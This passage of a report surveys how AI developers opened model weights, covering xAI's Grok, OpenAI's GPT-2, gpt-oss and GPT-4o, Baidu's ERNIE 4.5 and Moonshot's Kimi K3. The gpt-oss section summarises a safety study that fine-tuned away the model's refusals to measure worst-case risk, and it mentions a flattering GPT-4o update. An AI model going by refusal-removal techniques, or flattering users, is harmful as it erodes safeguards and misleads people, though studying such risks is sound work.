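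Other evidence supports these two pages, neither of which would settle the matter alone. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, an anonymous summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that users were still asking where the model was about a year after the promise. The software developer Alan West wrote in *Open-Source LLMs You Can Actually Run Today vs. Waiting for Grok 3* that Grok 3 "remains firmly closed". Both sources are weak, but several news sites covered Grok 2's release within two days, so xAI is very unlikely to have published Grok 3 without anyone noticing.

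By 5 December 2026, the weights were 285 days overdue. Even if "about 6 months" meant eight, they were more than seven months late.

xAI does not appear to have explained the delay. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it on 2 February 2026. That was six days before Musk repeated the promise, so the purchase cannot have ended the plan by itself. The combined company then listed its shares in June, in what SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) called the biggest initial public offering on record. New shareholders might object to giving away a model that cost a great deal to train, but there is no public evidence that any did.

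The company has continued to publish software. In January 2026 it released the program that chooses posts for X's main feed, and in July it released Grok Build, a tool for writing code with AI. These releases do not make Grok any more open, because Grok Build still needs a model to work and Grok's weights stay on the company's servers.

### The hardware Grok needs

Few people could run either published model at home. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) gives the size of the Grok-1 torrent as 318 gigabytes and estimates that the model would need about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory. Four 80-gigabyte data-centre cards would provide that much, but would leave almost no room for the text being processed. The torrent's size is about one byte for each of the 314 billion parameters, so the weights xAI released were evidently already quantised to 8 bits, half the usual precision.

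In a mixture-of-experts model such as Grok-1, parts of the network come in several versions, called experts, and a small component selects which ones to use for each token. Grok-1 has eight experts and uses two per token, so about 79 billion parameters are active at a time. This makes the model faster but saves little memory, because the next token may use different experts.

Hobbyists reduced the file further. The 6-bit version in *Grok-1 GGUF Quantizations*, an unofficial collection on Hugging Face, takes up about 260 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, the parameters alone would still need 157 gigabytes, compared with 32.5 gigabytes for the largest LLaMA.

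Grok 2 is slightly smaller, with about 270 billion parameters, but xAI published it at higher precision, as 42 files totalling roughly 500 gigabytes. xAI's instructions specify eight graphics cards with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. The suggested command rounds the weights to 8 bits as it loads them, so each card holds about 34 gigabytes of weights and has some memory left for the conversation.

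These requirements probably limited what people did with Grok 2. A late count on its Hugging Face page showed 7,813 downloads in a month, seven fine-tunes and one merge, and no commercial hosting service offered it through the site. Hobbyists made far more fine-tunes and merges from the restored copy of Miqu, which was about a quarter of Grok 2's size and had far less competition when it appeared.

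It is unclear what hardware Grok 3 would need to run. xAI trained it on about 200,000 graphics cards, according to TechBriefly, but that is little guide to what running it would take.

### Safety testing before publication

xAI published no safety results with either file. For Grok-1, it described the architecture and the licence and left it at that. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture of experts* (2024) expected the model to have little or no safety training, because xAI had not tuned it using people's ratings of its answers. This is normal for a base model. It also means that whatever xAI had learned about the chatbot's behaviour on X was a poor guide to the file that people downloaded.

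Grok 2 had gone through that later training, so it probably refused some requests. Its Hugging Face page explains how to download and run the model, but not how xAI tested it. The licence makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". xAI may well have run tests privately, but outsiders had no results to check.

The timing made the omission look worse. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* noted that earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial text, a problem xAI had then tried to fix. Any filters xAI used on its own servers did not come with the weights.

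Any testing of the Grok 3 version that xAI plans to publish is still private. In September 2026 the company publicised an evaluation by LatchBio, a biology software firm, which found that Grok 4.6 refused dangerous biological queries more reliably than any other leading system. That is encouraging for Grok 4.6 as a hosted service, but it is little help in judging Grok 3, particularly once anyone can fine-tune it.

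### Why xAI published its old models

The timing of both releases is consistent with Musk's rivalry with OpenAI. He helped found OpenAI and has complained for years about what it became. Fortune (2023) quotes a post in which he called it "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". He sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024 and promised Grok-1's weights less than two weeks later. Because he was suing OpenAI for being closed, he had an obvious interest in not running a closed company himself, a connection Analytics India Magazine made when the weights came out.

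The same motive explains Grok 2's release less well. Musk promised it right after OpenAI published gpt-oss, which suggests that xAI did not want to look like the more closed of the two. But the restrictive licence made the release a weak way to embarrass a rival, if that was the aim, and Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) found Musk's criticism of OpenAI hollow in view of those terms.

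Malik (2025), in *Elon Musk Open-Sources Old Grok AI Model To Woo Developers*, thought xAI wanted to win over developers, and The National's *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* (2025) also mentioned the appeal to start-ups and researchers. That motive is plausible for Grok-1, whose GitHub page has more than 52,000 stars. But stars work like bookmarks, so they show interest rather than use, and xAI has hardly updated the page since August 2024. If xAI had mainly wanted developers to build on Grok 2, it would have chosen a simpler licence and released a smaller version alongside it. The tools it published in 2026 look like a better attempt, since they attract developers to Grok without giving the model away.

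xAI also gave up little by opening the models because they were old. Few paying customers would have left Grok 4 for a free copy of Grok 2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones at about four months, and xAI waited more than a year to open Grok 2. If the lag was similar in 2025, other developers' open models had caught up with Grok 2 long before its open release. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* named four newer Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, as the leading open models at the time.

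The low commercial value of old models explains why xAI had little to lose by opening them, but not why Grok 3 was still closed in December 2026. By then it was much older than Grok 2 had been when xAI opened it, and xAI had followed it with Grok 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Under the rule Musk gave in 2025, Grok 3 should have been opened long before. It may still have too much in common with models the company sells, or preparing the files may be a chore that nobody has made a priority. Musk's complaint about fighting fires makes the second explanation quite believable, and the low value of a superseded model also gives the company little reason to hurry.

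### What a promised date is worth

Musk has made a few dated promises about Grok that can be checked. One concerned the launch of Grok 3, not the release of its weights. In July 2024, Musk said the model would arrive by the end of the year. It did not, as *xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time, adding to a trend* (2025) reported two days after the deadline.

| What Musk promised | When | Date implied | What happened |
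|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 weights within the week | 11 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | On time |
| Grok 3 launch by the end of the year | July 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 48 days late |
| Grok 2 weights, probably within a few months | February 2025 | Mid-2025 | August 2025 |
| Grok 2 weights the following week | Early August 2025 | About 17 August 2025 | About a week late |
| Grok 3 weights in about six months | 23 August 2025 | About 23 February 2026 | At least 285 days late |

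The promises of a week or so were accurate to within days, presumably because xAI had already decided to publish and had the files nearly ready. The vaguer and longer ones slipped. This is a rough pattern at best, since there were only five promises and two were about the same release, but it is a reason to give more weight to how far away a date is than to how firmly someone states it.

Other companies have met deadlines of similar length. Google DeepMind met its six-month deadline for AlphaFold 3 under pressure from scientists, and Mistral published Large 4 within the month it had named. The launch plans for Large 4, ERNIE 4.5 and Kimi K3 all included an open release, so testing and publicity were already tied to it. xAI had no partner or customer waiting for Grok 3's weights, as far as outsiders can tell, and missing the date had few consequences beyond some complaints on Reddit.

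A missed date should also lower the estimate that the release will happen at all. By how much depends on how late such releases usually are. Suppose a forecaster starts out 80% confident that xAI will eventually publish Grok 3. Let *s* be the chance that a release which is really coming would still be outstanding after 285 days. The updated probability is then:

0.8 × *s* ÷ (0.8 × *s* + 0.2)

If half of such releases arrive within 60 days of the promised date, and half of the remainder in each further 60 days, *s* is about 4% and the forecaster's confidence falls to 13%. If the typical delay is a year instead, *s* is about 58% and confidence falls only to 70%. These starting figures are invented, and xAI's record is too short to show which delay is more realistic. Musk eventually delivered everything else in the table, which favours the one-year assumption, though none of it was nearly this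 late.

How to act on such a promise depends on which mistake would do more harm. A start-up that had planned a product around having Grok 3's weights in spring 2026 would have been left with nothing to run, and would have done better to choose a model it could already download. For someone worried about misuse, the risk is being unprepared, because xAI could still publish the weights with a week's notice, as it did with Grok-1, leaving outsiders very little time to arrange tests.

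## OpenAI, 2019 to 2026: GPT-2, gpt-oss and GPT-4o

OpenAI published every version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, then released no language model's weights for nearly six years. Musk sued the company in 2024 for being too closed. In August 2025 it released the weights of two new models, called gpt-oss. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users petitioned for that model's weights but did not get them.

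### GPT-2: withheld in February, published by November

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Given an opening sentence, the model could write a page of fairly coherent prose. About half its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. Others were repetitive, strayed from the subject or described fires burning under water.

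OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and published only the smallest version, about a twelfth of the full size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

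The company later described the February release as the first stage of a plan, but at the time it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It announced a staged release in May.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version published |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

The final GPT-2 release came 264 days after the announcement, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported it the same day. Until then, OpenAI offered no public service for the largest version, so it was more closed than a model behind an API, though some outsiders had access from May onwards. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) names four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of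 International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI gave partners the model under a non-commercial agreement, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both.

No leak of GPT-2 from a partner seems to have come to light. Meta's LLaMA, which went to many more recipients, leaked within a week. Solaiman and colleagues recognised that each additional partner made a hack or leak more likely. They also found that every agreement took long negotiation, which kept the number of partners small regardless of what OpenAI wanted.

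### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people believed news stories that GPT-2 had written. In their first surveys, the model continued a real New York Times article, and the researchers picked its most readable outputs. People found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time, and those of the two larger versions about 75%. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

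Picking the best attempts shows what a propagandist with an editor could achieve, but it hides how often the model fails. Kreps and McCain therefore ran another survey with unselected stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a score from 1 to 10.

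The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Many readers explained away mistakes if the story seemed plausible, although one noticed that a story seemed to describe two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. None wrote that a machine might be the author.

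OpenAI said the results made it more inclined to publish the largest version of GPT-2, which was only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version it had released three months earlier. The largest version scored 0.19 points higher than that version, but 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter one. A developer that compares each stage only with the previous one can approve a large increase as a series of small ones. The survey also covered only one news item, so it did not measure how well GPT-2 would write spam or fake reviews.

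### Detectors and signs of misuse

OpenAI also built programs to recognise GPT-2's text. A simple one, which counted words and pairs of words, was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Another, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time for the largest version.

OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector working alone, and thought a website would probably need 99.9% or more. Suppose a site receives a million comments and GPT-2 wrote 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written comments, but it also flags 49,500 human-written ones. GPT-2 therefore wrote only 16% of the flagged comments. At 99.9% accuracy, the figure rises to 91%.

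Fine-tuning the model can make detection even harder. One of OpenAI's detectors, which used GPT-2 to calculate how likely a text was, fell in accuracy from at least 83% to 76% on text from a copy fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got passable propaganda in each style. Another group's detector, GROVER, missed most of this text but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The team pointed out that such a detector can still be useful, because if it flags even one or two percent of an account's posts, an investigator has reason to suspect a language model.

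OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing and a few explicit plans, but no code or attacks. OpenAI thought press coverage of the launch had prompted the discussion, most of which had faded by mid-May. The participants seemed to understand little about machine learning.

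This was reasonable evidence that amateurs would not soon misuse GPT-2, but much weaker evidence about skilled criminals and governments, who do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The forum users also had access only to the smaller versions, so their behaviour could not show what people would do with the largest.

### Two students reproduce GPT-2

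By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was working on a copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* Leahy promised to publish a full-sized version on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, Leahy decided not to publish it.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their replication of GPT-2 in late August. They had no previous experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain how they adapted the published code for GROVER, a similar model. OpenAI had described its training data only briefly, as web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so the students collected such pages themselves. They removed duplicates, very short pages and Wikipedia, then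 trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most test texts.

The computing was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided it free. That price would deter a casual forum user, but once the students had posted their weights, anyone could get them for free. One capable group's decision to publish was therefore enough to end the secrecy, even if every other group was cautious.

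Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding GPT-2 could work only if the model was hard to reproduce, which it evidently was not. They also argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. OpenAI's team agreed about this benefit, but replied that public models also enable misuse and that no detector catches everything. The detection argument was probably the weaker part of the students' case, because OpenAI got its best detection results by fine-tuning RoBERTa, which was already public and less suited to generating text.

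According to MIT Technology Review, other researchers thought the replications had made OpenAI's caution pointless. A comparable model became public about six months after the announcement, more than two months before OpenAI released its own weights. OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman, who had led the 2019 report, later wrote that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The nine months did produce the surveys and detectors, but it is impossible to tell whether the staged release prevented any harm, since hardly any misuse was visible.

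OpenWebText, the collection of web pages from the students' reproduction, was getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

### gpt-oss: new models built for open release

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its main language models closed, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, but added that some colleagues disagreed (Willison, 2025). By 1 April the company was planning to release an open model in the coming months, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, mentioned businesses that wanted to run a model on their own machines and keep full control of their data (Willison, 2025).

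OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It built these new models for open release and had not sold them as a closed service beforehand. Its own API did not offer them at launch. They are therefore not examples of closed models that a developer opened later.

The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller 21 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, like Grok-1, and use 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion parameters per token, respectively. OpenAI stores most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model takes up about 65 gigabytes and runs on one data-centre graphics card. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory. Miqu was a rounded copy of a better original, but OpenAI rounded gpt-oss before the last stage of training, which let the models adapt to the lower precision.

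OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) claims "near-parity" between the larger model and o4-mini, a closed model from April of that year, on core reasoning tests. It puts the smaller model level with o3-mini, another closed model, on common tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which came out the same day, is a little more modest: the larger model beats o3-mini and "approaches" o4-mini. The similarity was strongest in mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Elsewhere the closed models kept a clearer lead, by OpenAI's own figures:

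| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 14 languages, answered correctly | 81.3% | 75.7% | 80.7% | 85.2% |
| Short factual questions, answered correctly | 16.8% | 6.7% | Not given | 23.4% |
| Questions about people, answered wrongly | 49.1% | 53.2% | Not given | 36.1% |
| Attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions, resisted | 83.2% | 88.1% | Not given | 99.3% |

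Someone who wanted o4-mini's skill at mathematics on a private computer thus had a good substitute within four months of its release. The weights of o3-mini and o4-mini stayed closed, and nobody could use gpt-oss to check how those models worked. Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

### The postponement and the early upload

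In July, OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over what heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* calls security concerns. Altman said the models needed more safety tests because nobody could take the weights back after publication. OpenAI released the models weeks later.

A few days before the launch, people noticed an upload of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether anyone copied all the weights, but the technical specifications leaked. OpenAI used the leak in a sample conversation in its launch post. A user says that details of gpt-oss-120b have leaked and asks the model to find out how many experts it has. After more than 27 calls to a web-browsing tool, the model finds an article with the right answer, 128 in each of its 36 layers.

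Even a complete copy would have brought the release forward by only a few days, as with Llama 3.1 405B. An upload during safety testing would be more serious, because the developer could no longer act on a bad result.

### Retraining gpt-oss to be dangerous

Developers often report how reliably an open model refuses dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the resulting model could be. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it and then tested it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

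The team considered an attacker with technical skill, access to specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Of the three kinds of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, the team worked on biology and cybersecurity. It left out the third, AI's ability to improve itself, because gpt-oss was far from the company's threshold for that risk.

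The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

For biology, the team then trained gpt-oss, with access to a web browser, on public and in-house question sets. Early tests had shown that the model was especially weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team therefore had o3, a stronger closed model, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text, and blocked websites that gave away the solutions.

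Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. They also tested three open models from China, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download.

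| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Too close to call |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

The extra training proved worthwhile on the long-answer test, where OpenAI's released model scores zero because it refuses to answer. Once training had removed the refusals, the model beat the experts' level of 20%. It still scored below the experts on both tests of laboratory errors. No model matched the 12 scientists with doctorates who set the standard for the unpublished procedures.

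The cybersecurity training achieved very little. On professional challenges, the retrained model scored three points below o3, and its small gain over the original could have been due to chance. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time or giving up early. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

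OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field.

Three outside parties checked the method: the AI evaluator METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI showed them a draft and some unpublished details, and answered questions for an hour. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. Among other changes, it added the training data on faulty procedures and a new test whose answers were not online.

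One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI turned down was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best, which could have raised the scores. OpenAI had tried this on part of the cybersecurity work, where it never added more than four percentage points, and expected little from doing it everywhere. That decision was defensible, although the reviewers evidently wanted more certainty. An hour of questions is also little scrutiny for a release that nobody can reverse.

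### What the test could settle

If OpenAI's staff had pushed gpt-oss to the High level, that would have been a nearly decisive reason not to release it, because others might have done the same and the company could not have recalled the files.

The good result is harder to rely on because it comes from one very skilled team that failed with the data and tools of mid-2025, and people who downloaded the weights can keep trying for years. Wallace and colleagues suggest methods that might work better, including larger and more varied training sets, software that divides a task among several agents, and further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They also tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss rather than the published files, though the two were similar in ability.

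OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cuts mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had been trained without the cuts and had its refusals removed for the test. gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the cuts had evidently done little to limit it. This is consistent with the research that Bengio and colleagues cited on removing harmful material altogether, because a model can still learn a great deal from half a dataset.

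In SecureBio's own tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, the best open model available to SecureBio. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained model in biology. Within weeks, gpt-oss's small lead over other open models had almost disappeared. Nobody had maliciously fine-tuned the other models, so their worst-case capabilities were probably higher than their scores suggest.

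Relative comparisons have the same weakness here as they did in GPT-2's last stage. If each new open model is allowed to beat the best existing one by four points, ten releases can raise the level by 40 points without any single developer appearing responsible. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute danger as well. OpenAI did so by also testing gpt-oss against its High threshold.

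When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the models. xAI published Grok 2 the same month without any safety results.

### GPT-4o and the petitions for its weights

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and many people knew it simply as ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it from the chatbot in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. On 13 February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, along with three other models, including o4-mini. People who had downloaded gpt-oss could keep using a close equivalent of o4-mini indefinitely, but GPT-4o's admirers had no such option. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI said only that the retired models would remain available to developers through the API.

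Several campaigns asked for GPT-4o's weights. The Change.org petition *Save GPT-4o* proposed publishing them under a non-commercial research licence and described the model as a source of comfort and a friend to many. The user group #keep4o demanded the model's return to ChatGPT, a public apology, and the weights for its text abilities alone. Another petition had 1,234 signatures the day after the model's retirement, according to its organiser (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*).

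OpenAI defended the retirement by pointing to low demand, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). *Save GPT-4o* objected that free users could not choose the model and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to newer ones. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the request for weights.

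The similarly sized campaign over AlphaFold 3 had won a promise within a week, but a journal's rules supported those scientists' demand. GPT-4o's users could cancel their subscriptions, but OpenAI had presumably taken that into account when it decided to retire the model.

Damore cited xAI's release of Grok-1 as a precedent, but xAI published only the base model. A base version of GPT-4o would have lacked most of the personality the petitioners wanted back, because that personality came largely from later training.

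OpenAI also had reasons to refuse, though they may not have been decisive. It was still offering GPT-4o to developers. It also could not have removed the April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, from copies that people ran themselves. Some of the people asking for the weights were strongly attached to the model, so a similar fault could have affected them more than most.

Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions without waiting for an answer. Without the weights, they could only imitate the model, for example by prompting another model to write in its style or by fine-tuning an open model on saved conversations, as Vicuna's developers had done. By 5 December 2026, GPT-4o's weights had been closed for 936 days.

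OpenAI does not appear to have opened any other language model that it first offered as closed since it finished releasing GPT-2. Its newer open weights include gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, which consists of versions of the two gpt-oss models fine-tuned to check content against a written policy. OpenAI had probably not released a general successor to gpt-oss by the spring of 2026, when a user of its forum asked in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models* for one with 48 billion parameters, distilled from the closed GPT-5.5.

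## ERNIE 4.5 and Kimi K3: weights published after the service opened

Some developers now announce a date for publishing a model's weights and sell access in the meantime. The Chinese search company Baidu did this with its language model ERNIE 4.5, and the Beijing start-up Moonshot did it with Kimi K3. Mistral later did the same with Large 4 in October 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, never promised GPT-4o's weights to the people who petitioned for them.

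| Model | Opening announced | Service opened | Weights published | Days closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 14 February 2025, for 30 June | 16 March 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 106 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, for 27 July at the latest | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026, for the end of the month | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 |

### Baidu's change of mind

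Baidu was one of the first companies to launch a ChatGPT rival, and it kept its main ERNIE models closed for nearly two years. Macao News' *Baidu ‘throws a Molotov’ into the AI world* (2025) notes that the company had supported a proprietary business model, which its chief executive, Robin Li, had publicly defended.

In February 2025 Li told an audience in Dubai that if a company opens its technology, "a lot of people will be curious enough to try it". The same week Baidu wrote on WeChat that it would launch the ERNIE 4.5 series over the coming months and make it open source from 30 June. RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025), a Reuters report, also gives figures that help explain the change. In January Baidu's chatbot had 13 million monthly users in mainland China, against 33.7 million for DeepSeek and 78.6 million for ByteDance's Doubao.

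The Decoder attributed Baidu's reversal to pressure from DeepSeek, which had won its users with models that anyone could download. Fortune (2025) reported that Baidu had added DeepSeek's R1 to its own search engine by the time ERNIE 4.5 launched on 16 March. Baidu also made its chatbot free several weeks earlier than planned. It was losing users and no longer charging for the service, so it had little to gain from keeping the weights private.

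### Which ERNIE 4.5 became public

Baidu published ten models on 30 June as planned, ranging from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, according to *Baidu open-sources Ernie 4.5 multimodal AI model* (Fan, 2025). All ten have the Apache 2.0 licence. Baidu's instructions for the largest model, in *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT* (2025), specify sixteen graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 848 gigabytes, too much for eight such cards. The smallest model needs about 0.6 gigabytes and could run on a phone.

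The table's figure of 106 days is correct only if these were the models Baidu had been serving since March, which is uncertain. TechTarget treats them as one family that Baidu first introduced in a closed version. Baidu described the ERNIE 4.5 it offered through its API as a single model trained jointly on several kinds of data. The largest published models fit that description, since Baidu trained them on both text and images.

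But the service changed between March and the release in June. On 25 April Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, which its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, said was based on ERNIE 4.5 and was better and cheaper. Huanqiu's *百度CTO王海峰:飞桨文心开发者已达2185万* (2025) reports that the new version could process requests at eight times the rate of the old one. None of the ten published models has "Turbo" in its name. TMTPost's *Baidu Open-Sources Wenxin 4.5 Series Models* reports that Baidu made the ten available through its cloud API on the day it published them, which suggests that it was not already selling them there.

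Baidu does not appear to have said which of the ten released models, if any, it was serving to users in March. The safest reading is that 106 days later it published models closely related to the one it had served. This was still more useful than xAI's release of Grok-1, because Baidu included models tuned for conversation as well as base models.

### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and opened it the same day through its website, apps and an API. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the full weights by 27 July. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios pointed out in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

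Moonshot chose to delay K3's weights, which was not its usual practice. In April it had released Kimi K2.6 as a service and a download at the same time, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). Moonshot said it was working with "inference partners", companies that would run K3 for their own customers, and with the volunteers who maintain the necessary software, so that everything would work on release. It did not mention safety testing.

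Moonshot may also have benefited from being the only seller of K3 for eleven days, though less than it might have hoped. Three days after unveiling the model, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot was turning away.

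Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering the model that day through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Some of these providers probably had the weights early, since it is hard to prepare servers for a model this large in a few hours. If so, K3 had gated weights for part of the eleven days. No early upload seems to have come to light, and a leak would have made the weights public only days sooner.

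The K3 model that Moonshot published was probably the one customers had been using. Its scores on all eight programming tests in the launch post are the same on its download page. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moonshot may have copied the figures from the post, and several scores on other tests changed. But Moonshot announced no retraining between the launch and the publication of the weights, whereas Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before publishing it.

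### A 1.56-terabyte download

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as Grok-1. It is a mixture-of-experts model that selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Moonshot AI trained it to work with 4-bit weights from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. The small published file is therefore the intended version of the model, as with gpt-oss, whereas the Miqu file was a rounded copy of a better original.

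The format Moonshot used takes about 4.25 bits per weight, so 2.8 trillion weights would take up roughly 1.49 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts of the model are stored more precisely. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours.

K3's weights alone would take up the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte graphics cards. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors joined by very fast links for serving many customers efficiently, but this is not a minimum for running the model. The model card lists one type of Dell server as compatible, and eight of the Nvidia B300 chips it uses have more than 2 terabytes of memory in total. A criminal group could rent such a machine, but few hobbyists could afford to, and K3, unlike ERNIE 4.5, was released without a smaller version they could use instead.

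Moonshot wrote in *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report released with the weights, that it published them to help future research and speed up the deployment and adoption of advanced AI.

### A stricter licence for cloud companies

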